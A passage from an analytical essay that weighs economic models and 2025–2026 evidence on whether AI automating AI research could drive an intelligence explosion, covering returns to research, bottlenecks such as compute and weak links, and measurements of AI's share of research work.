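Thorstad's objection would succeed if diminishing returns in AI software were steep enough to put r below 1, or soon became so. Present estimates can't rule out either possibility. They come from a young field that may have had many easy ideas left, and from a period when researchers could keep testing methods on larger computers than anyone had used before. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would lose that source of new ideas.

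Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. But chess ratings, as Ord explains, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. When a program's rating rises by the same amount each year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent are multiplied by the same factor, so progress that is linear in rating is exponential in odds. The feedback loop depends on how much research a better AI system could do, which neither scale measures.

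AI Impacts objects that feedback loops are common in technology and seldom come to dominate it. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips, yet this has not set off an explosion in hardware. One explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that a loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its steps, so one weak step can make the whole loop weak. Improvements in chips have depended mostly on engineers and factories, and doubling computing power has done little to increase the supply of either.

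Full automation would strengthen that step. If AI did all the research on AI software, doubling the software's efficiency would double the research workforce. At an r of 1.4 and a lambda of 1, the next doubling would take only 64 percent more work, so it would come sooner. The record of ordinary feedback loops is therefore good evidence that partial automation need not cause an explosion, since people still supply most of the research effort. It is weaker evidence about full automation, which no industry has yet achieved.

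### More researchers or better ones

So far, each improvement in software has meant that the same chips can run more researchers of the same quality. Ord points out that this is an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and not really the intelligence explosion Good had in mind. It could produce billions of researchers who are no cleverer than the first.

Developers can often choose between making a model cheaper and making it better. In Forethought's example, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much the same things as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 more cheaply, while GPT-4 could do things that GPT-3.5 couldn't. A method that halves the compute needed for training lets a company train an equally good model for half the cost, or a better one for the same cost. Forethought notes that developers have generally been more excited by better models than by cheaper ones.

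Ord regards the efficiency version as something of a lower limit, because AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would help more. If a hundred mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, a small gain in ability might be worth more than a large gain in numbers. But intelligence may also be harder to improve. Ho and Whitfill note that it has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r, and that nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as clever is worth two others. There is also no agreed scale for measuring "twice as clever".

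Existing estimates of r add to the confusion because they mostly measure how efficiently AI models can be trained, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them. The two kinds of efficiency may well improve at different rates, and it is unclear how many extra researchers a gain in training efficiency is worth.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models improvements in AI's capability and efficiency separately. The usual version of Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this implication, the paper divides research into tasks. It defines capability as the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

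In this model, progress keeps speeding itself up only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Rapid gains in efficiency alone aren't enough, because the tasks that still need people hold back overall progress. If only capability improves quickly, the same amount of computation has to cover more and more tasks, so the artificial workforce never grows.

The paper measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. It uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The paper estimates that each doubling of this length lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. It then estimates returns to research effort at 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

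Both central figures are above 1, but the one for efficiency is so close to 1 that the result could easily change. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the paper's random draws from the plausible range for each quantity. As the paper warns, this is not a 49 percent chance of an explosion, because that share depends on how wide a range one chooses for each quantity. It is more informative that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the draws, and that uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving mattered more than all the other uncertainties combined. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten.

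In the model, people always keep some share of the tasks, however small, so it describes the approach to full automation but not what would follow. It also counts higher-quality work on a task as a gain in efficiency. An AI that chose research projects much better than any person could would therefore be modeled as a more efficient human researcher, even though the AI's choices might lead to discoveries that no number of human-level researchers would have made.

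### Adding chips and the wider economy

All these calculations leave out growth in the supply of compute. This makes it easier to see whether software progress could speed up on its own, but AI companies are buying more chips every year, and better AI helps them earn the money to do so.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these effects in a model with several research sectors. Progress in one sector can help the others, as when better software speeds up chip design. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

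Loops that would each die out alone can therefore produce an acceleration together. Using the same approach, Cunningham and colleagues show that this can be tested by adding the strengths of the software and economic loops and checking whether the total exceeds 1. Suppose r for software is only 0.8, but AI also raises a company's income, and the chips and data the company buys with that income contribute another 0.3. The total is then 1.1, and progress speeds up. This process is much like the one in Kremer's account of history, with computers in place of people.

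In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI did all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate did not change this outcome as long as automation advanced fast enough.

Because the figure is as low as 5 percent, an explosion might not have to wait for robots that can run laboratories and factories. Six years is still several times as long as the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculated for a tenfold increase in the pace of software progress, though infinite growth is a much more extreme outcome. A company can install better software almost immediately but may need years to build a chip factory. The economic loops are therefore likely to matter most if software progress is not quite strong enough to speed up by itself.

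### Growth without infinity

At an r of 1.5, the doublings in the first table would take no more than about 29 months in total, however many there were, so efficiency would become infinite at the end of that time. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Nobody who works with these models seems to think that anything will actually become infinite. Like Roodman's curve, the model must fail before that point, but it could still be useful if it described progress accurately over a large range.

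Ord found that reaching a singularity is much harder than Jones's equation suggests. His paper also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent of $A$ in the combined equation, $1 + \lambda - \beta$. If $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 2/3$, the returns to research effort are 1.5, while Ord's r is about 1.33. Both definitions put the threshold at 1, but other values are not directly comparable.

In Jones's equation, any growth that keeps speeding up in this way ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the equation's form. With other equations, a quantity can outgrow every exponential and still be finite at every date. For example, a quantity might grow from 10 to 100 in one year, to 10,000 in the next, and to 100 million in the year after that. The number of zeros doubles each year, whereas under exponential growth it would rise by the same amount each year.

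Growth of this kind might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their numbers grew, for example by learning from the others' work. Under Jones's equation alone, this would require something of a coincidence, since even a small stepping-on-toes effect could prevent it. Ord found a more important reason to expect such growth, which is that each pass through the loop takes time.

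AI research goes in rounds. Researchers design an improvement, test it, perhaps train a new model, and only then use the result in further research. The equations above leave out this delay and treat improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain in efficiency immediately helping to produce the next. Ord compares the rounds to the howl when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. The sound has to travel from the speaker back to the microphone before it can get louder again. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume steps up about every tenth of a second.

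Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, such as a week, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round produces a finite gain, so the total gain by that date is also finite, however much the gains grow from one round to the next. A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

A singularity, in which an AI's ability becomes infinite in a finite time, also requires the rounds of improvement to get shorter fast enough. If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's speed explosion, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The AI's ability would become infinite by the end of that time even if each round added only one unit. If the rounds instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit.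 There would then be no singularity, even if each round multiplied the AI's ability by an enormous and growing factor.

It seems very unlikely that a full round of AI research could take almost no time. Some self-improvement loops are already short, because an AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the program that manages its work. But Ord expects the gains from any such loop to run out quickly if nothing else about the system changes. Larger improvements take months, or decades for new chipmaking methods.

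He thinks an intelligence explosion might therefore go through several phases. At first AI improves exponentially at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and later it levels off as the system approaches some limit on its abilities. If each round made AI 20 percent better and the time per round fell from six months to one month, AI would go from getting 1.44 times better each year to getting nearly nine times better, and would keep that rate until it neared the limit.

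This also makes an explosion hard to recognise from its early stages. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. The growth rate is rising, but if it kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would never become infinite. A few months of data also don't show how much longer the rise will last. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the equation. A value of r above 1 is some evidence for a singularity, but the generation time, and how far it can fall, may be just as informative.

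For most practical purposes, how fast growth would get and how long it would last matter much more than whether it would become infinite. Ord himself warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the growth curve didn't change. If automation made research ten times as fast and had no further effect, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would have made in a decade.

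## What could hold progress back when thinking is cheap

Jones's equation counts researchers but leaves out the other inputs research needs, such as chips for experiments, laboratories, data and sometimes permission. Human-level research AI would directly add only to the supply of researchers. How much that would speed up research depends on whether extra work by AI can replace the other inputs.

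Gas and electricity are substitutes for heating a home, because a household with free electricity could keep warm without gas. A bicycle needs a frame and two wheels, so frames and wheels are complements. A workshop with 100 wheels can build only 50 bicycles, even if frames are free.

Most inputs fall somewhere in between. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma). When one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, $\sigma$ is the percentage by which firms raise their use of the first relative to the second. For frames and wheels, $\sigma$ is zero. If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcer one sets a ceiling on output.

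### Weak links in the economy

Economists call this kind of input a weak link. The term goes back to another model by Kremer, named after the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986 the O-rings became brittle in the cold and leaked, and the shuttle exploded despite the quality of its other parts.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to computing. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that electricity, engines, antibiotics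 and the internet may have been needed just to keep up that pace.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show how automation can continue for centuries without speeding up growth. In their model, machines gradually take over the economy's many tasks, which complement one another. Machine-made goods become cheap, so people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever still needs human work. Economists call this shift Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the economy can grow at a steady rate. In one example, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks approaches zero.

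Steady growth during two centuries of automation is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if machines could do everything. In the same model, automating all production makes the growth rate rise without limit. Automating all research can make output infinite within a finite time, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If $\sigma$ were exactly 1, automating a large enough fraction of the tasks could also do this.

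### How much weak links slow an explosion

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this argument. They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks make up a share $s$ of the economy, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that work a person could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third. The formula gives these results:

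| Elasticity of substitution | Output with unlimited software | Output with unlimited remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 times | 1.14 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.38 times |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited remote work would make the economy less than a fifth larger. But the gains rise rapidly as the share of the economy with unlimited productivity approaches 100 percent. At the same elasticity, infinite productivity in 95 percent of the economy would multiply output by about 3.6, compared with 7 for 99 percent and 19 for 99.9 percent.

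In their full model, discoveries improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. To fit the model to American history, they needed to know what share of tasks machines had done at different times, so they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. They call this a "heroic measurement". The estimated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023.

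They then look at two possible futures. If AI continues the average pattern since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. That explosion doesn't happen if some essential tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks do, growth eventually slows to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

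These forecasts depend heavily on uncertain inputs. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 at 19 percent instead of 13. In the current version, machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, but that advantage falls to 0.1 points if ChatGPT overestimated the rate of automation by a factor of two. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) quotes 13 percent annual growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30 percent because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume.

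A more important limitation, for an argument about research AI, is that the model assumes research is automated at the same pace as everything else, because it treats discoveries as something firms buy with ordinary output. It doesn't cover AI that could do all research while people still did much of the other work. In that case, the weak links in the wider economy would remain, but a shortage of people would no longer hold back research.

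### Compute for experiments

Full automation would replace researchers but not the chips that research needs, so a shortage of chips could still hold research back. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can replace compute in AI research. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers were substitutes, the companies should have greatly increased their compute per employee.

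As compute became cheaper relative to wages, AI companies used more of it per researcher, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58. But this estimate treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever size of model a company is working on. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which companies need experiments close to the size of their largest models. Those models grew so fast that a large experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The elasticity then came out at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

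If the elasticity is above 1, extra AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips, and progress speeds up by itself if the returns to research effort are high enough. If it is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort. Progress could then keep speeding up only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would get faster and faster, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

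Their data can't show which version is right. They had 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Their staff counts include people who don't do research, and they estimated some salaries from job advertisements. They also assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which is the quantity they use the second version to study. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90 percent of its research and development compute and final training runs used 10 percent.

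Even if compute and researchers are complements, unlimited thinking might still raise research effort a lot. Suppose that thinking accounts for a third of the cost of AI research and compute for the rest. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited thinking would multiply research effort by 1.5 if the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5, and by 38 if it were 0.9. The larger increase would matter a great deal even if much of it went to duplicated work.

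Better researchers might also need less compute. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small experiments, and that more research could improve those predictions. But some methods that work in small models may fail in large ones. As an inexpensive way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling only the staff would help very little, compute is probably what limits progress.

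### Data and answers that are easy to check

AI developers have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of such text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have found another source of data. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the right answer. Automatic checking lets a model learn from far more attempts than people could grade.

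Ideas in biology are hard to test. To find out whether a drug prevents dementia, researchers may have to follow thousands of patients for years, and the result may still be unclear because the patients differ in age, genes and habits. AI biologists could propose a million drugs in an afternoon, but they would learn very little about which ones worked until someone tested them.

AI research is closer to programming, because an agent can change a training method, run a small test and see whether the model improved. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where such checks take little compute, such as in making models run more efficiently. They expect it to help less in designing new kinds of network, where a reliable test may require a large training run. They also cite research suggesting that most software progress has helped models learn more from the same data. If that continues,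 a shortage of data will matter less for AI research than for medicine.

### Tasks that still need people

Before AI can do all of research, the remaining human tasks limit how much the rest can help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for this limit. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ (alpha) of research tasks, then even with unlimited compute, research effort can rise by at most a factor of

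$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With the paper's elasticity of 0.61, the maximum gain is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90 percent. These gains are much larger than those from Jones and Tonetti's formula, partly because researchers freed from the automated tasks can all work on the others.

For progress to keep speeding up, this maximum has to rise faster than ideas get harder to find. Ignoring losses from duplicated work, the share of tasks that need people must fall by at least 24 percent each time ideas become twice as hard to find. If people were needed for 20 percent of tasks, that share would have to fall to about 15 percent. The paper's estimate of 3.45 for capability means automation is spreading about three and a half times as fast as necessary, though the true rate could be too slow.

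The estimate assumes that AI will keep taking over human tasks as it has so far. That could be wrong if the last tasks are of a different kind, such as deciding which questions are worth years of work. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow everything else.

Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to produce growth spurts. Suppose that two steps in training a model each use half the compute, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost no compute. Training becomes nearly twice as efficient, and then progress stalls until someone improves the other step. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can likewise get at most twice as fast on that chip. A few months of rapid improvement might therefore look like the start of an explosion but end once AI has made the improvements it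 is good at finding.

Partial automation could even discourage research. Aghion and colleagues imagine that each invention has one step that machines can do and another that needs people. If machines do their part almost instantly, new inventions replace old ones so quickly that companies earn very little from each. They then have no reason to pay for the human step, and research slows down.

Human-level research AI would remove all these limits, so they affect only when it arrives and how much research speeds up before then.

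### Faster AI research and a slower economy

AI might speed up its own development without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up AI research.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes four and a half months and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so the second takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. Suppose also that the first doubling makes AI 10 percent more useful to the economy, the second 5 percent, and the third 2.5 percent. AI software would then improve faster and faster, while growth in AI's usefulness to the economy would slow from about 2.2 percent a month to 1.5 percent, then 1 percent.

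Progress could accelerate in only some fields if existing methods were enough to make AI better than people at improving software, but developers had too little data to teach it practical work. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, but practical work often has no clear score to optimise. Cunningham and colleagues think that a narrow acceleration might also include many parts of mathematics and programming, and that progress there could eventually spread to other kinds of work.

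A narrow acceleration would be a break in the history of AI, but perhaps not of medicine or transport. AI that met the full definition of human-level research AI couldn't be this narrow. Even then, growth figures might not show how much had changed. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more for human well-being than any increase in economic growth.

### AI as a normal technology

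The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even very capable AI will transform society slowly. In a 2025 essay, they call AI a normal technology, meaning that they expect it to spread much as electricity and the internet did.

Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay of the same name, divides technological progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. A breakthrough at one stage doesn't complete the others. A model may do well on tests and still make a poor product, because tests don't show whether people can rely on it in their work.

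The main comparison is with factories that switched from steam to electricity. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained fairly little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory and the work, which took decades. AI may similarly require hospitals and companies to change how they train staff, share responsibility and check for mistakes. Where errors could kill someone, it is reasonable to demand evidence of safety before using AI, and collecting that evidence takes time.

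People also have to learn what a new tool can do. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were better at many difficult tasks in 2025, but fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users chose them on a given day that year, according to Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly. The journalist Derek Thompson cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI still can't work without supervision, so it can't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from beginning to end.

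The argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor find it strange that some readers adopted their view because they were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5. They think one product release should not change anyone's opinion about the long-term course of AI.

Narayanan has said that AI improving itself would be no exception to these patterns. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, he explained why he isn't very worried about this, but he also described the normal-technology framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Given that condition, he can't use the framework to rule out a discontinuity, so he needs a separate argument that AI research won't produce one.

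AI companies can use their own inventions without persuading anyone else to adopt them. As Chan and colleagues note, a company can use a better model in its research almost immediately. If law firms take twenty years to change their habits, the company loses some income, but its researchers don't have to wait. This is a better reply to the essay than the one in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), which suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

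AI could also become easier to adopt as it becomes more capable. People had to rearrange factories to make good use of electric motors, but an AI system as good as an experienced employee might be able to use a company's existing software, read its records and ask colleagues for help. Managers would still need to trust it, and the law might require a person to take responsibility. New companies could organise themselves around AI from the start, though they would need time to replace older ones.

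Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore most convincing about regulated industries and the whole economy, and least convincing about AI research. Slow adoption would protect people less well from misuse. Jones points out that a chain gets stronger only when every link improves, but damage to one link can be enough to break it.

### Explosive growth and the last tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments over whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. The main argument in favour is that if AI workers replaced people, more output would allow a larger workforce, which would in turn produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider objections such as regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can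 replace most human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it.

One objection Erdil and Besiroglu examine is that automation might be too gradual for growth ever to look explosive. AI needs more compute and data to learn harder tasks, and developers can acquire these only gradually. If AI could do the easiest tasks decades before the hardest, the gains would be spread over a long period. They reply that this would happen only if the hardest tasks needed many orders of magnitude more resources than the tasks that first affect economic growth.

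They add that even a delay of much more than 40 years might not prevent an explosion, because when tasks are complements, the last ones automated add the most. If AI took over 1 percent of tasks each year, the gains might be modest in the early years and enormous in the final ones. This agrees with Jones and Tonetti's formula. At their elasticity of 0.3, unlimited productivity in the first third of the economy raises output by less than a fifth, but extending it from 95 to 99 percent of the economy doubles output.

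Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect small effects from partial automation, but not from full automation. Someone who accepts that AI could eventually do all human work but still expects ordinary growth has to name some other necessary input that would stay scarce.

### Delays and ceilings

A limit that time or further research can loosen delays a break rather than prevents it. Slow adoption, for example, might hold back AI's effects on hospitals for decades, but hospitals can change. A shortage of biological data could also last a long time, though better instruments and more laboratories would reduce it. If the delay is long enough, however, a forecast for this century may look much the same as if the break were impossible.

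Some jobs might always need people because customers want a human teacher or athlete. If spending shifted towards such jobs, they could keep economic growth low permanently. But they wouldn't stop artificial researchers from discovering new medicines or materials, so they are more of an obstacle to explosive economic growth than to a sharp acceleration in scientific progress.

A shortage of compute for experiments could prevent AI software progress from accelerating on its own if the elasticity really is close to zero. Progress would then depend on how fast companies could build chips and power stations. AI might help with both, so the shortage would probably slow the acceleration rather than rule it out. Chip factories take years to build, which makes an explosion lasting only a few months much less likely.

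Physical laws set more permanent limits. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly. A power station that turns 60 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity can never become twice as efficient, however clever its designers are. But people can build more power stations or use another source of energy, so a limit on one technology prevents a wider break only if there is no way around it.

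The hardest limit to get around may be the supply of useful discoveries. Aghion and colleagues compare researchers to people fishing in a pond, where better fishermen don't add fish. AI might still make some discoveries that people can't reach, because human scientists have to spend more and more of their lives learning what is already known, while an AI could take in far more of it. But if the returns to research effort fell below 1, progress would slow even with plenty of chips, data and willing customers.

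## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shows

No AI system can yet do all the work of human researchers, but current systems do enough of it to test parts of the argument. Mathematics is the easiest place to start because it needs no laboratories, patients or permits. If abundant AI reasoning alone can speed up any science, it should speed up mathematics.

### Mathematics and cryptography

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude far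 outpaced him near the end.

The proof was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, but nobody had to read it because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day, and a version of 76,000 lines followed within the week. Experts can take years to check a major proof by hand, so the computers saved time as well as doing difficult work.

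One famous proof is weak evidence about the pace of mathematics, because any conjecture goes from unproved to proved in a single step. AI Impacts left measures that go from zero to one in this way out of its survey. The share of attempted problems that AI solves is more informative. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts came with proof code a computer could check, which left roughly 400 for people to read.

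This is the closest thing so far to Karnofsky's Duplicator. No human mathematician knows enough to work on 4,000 problems from many fields, and no department could hire thousands of copies of one person. The stepping-on-toes effect was probably small, because copies working on separate problems don't duplicate each other's work.

But people had already posed the problems. A second batch of copies working through the same list would have repeated much of the first batch's work, and the remaining problems are presumably harder. To keep up the pace, someone has to do another part of mathematics, which is finding new questions worth answering. The 722 manuscripts are good evidence that copying works for problems people have already posed, but much weaker evidence that the whole field would speed up in proportion to the number of copies.

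HAWK was a proposed American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

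The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, or nearly $1,700 an hour, a rate few cryptographers charge. At $200 an hour, the same money would buy 500 hours of an expert's time, about three months of full-time work, but the experts who reviewed HAWK had not found the attack in two years. An AI researcher can therefore cost far more per hour than a person and still be cheaper for the result. A fairer comparison would include the cost of failed attacks on other systems, which companies have little reason to announce.

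### How much of AI research AI now does

AI research matters more to the argument than mathematics, because it is the only field in which better results directly produce better researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

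In a note on the website of METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, Thomas Kwa estimated how eight times as much code affects research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and their other work is 1, research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could do.

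Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that new code is as useful, line for line, as old code, which may not be true. If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher who spent no time on coding could have done only twice as much of everything, including coding. An eightfold increase in code would then mean that much of the extra code added very little.

Anthropic also surveyed 130 research employees in March 2026, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and people's difficulty in estimating such effects. The effect of a fourfold gain on the pace of research is also unclear. Redwood Research's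 *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall rate of AI progress, while Anthropic's own estimate implied a figure closer to 40.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while Claude does most of the work. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. About 30,000 agents were working inside the company at once in August, according to 杨 of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

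According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude graded how automated each kind was, so Anthropic was relying on its own product to assess that product's contribution.

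Even if the grades are right, 26 percent is a share of tasks, not a measure of speed. The list of tasks also changes as AI gets cheaper. Anthropic says its staff now use Claude for jobs they would otherwise never have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one type of software error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Such work raises Claude's share without replacing any human researcher.

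The formula for partial automation in the last section, with the same elasticity of 0.61, implies that unlimited AI labour on 26 percent of tasks could multiply research effort by at most about 2.2. A rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months is very fast, but most of the possible gain lies in the remaining tasks.

### A doubling of the pace at one company

If AI were speeding up AI research, better models should be arriving faster. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 checking whether they were, and reported its results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.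 METR found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

This surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the attribution to AI, which is the most important claim here.

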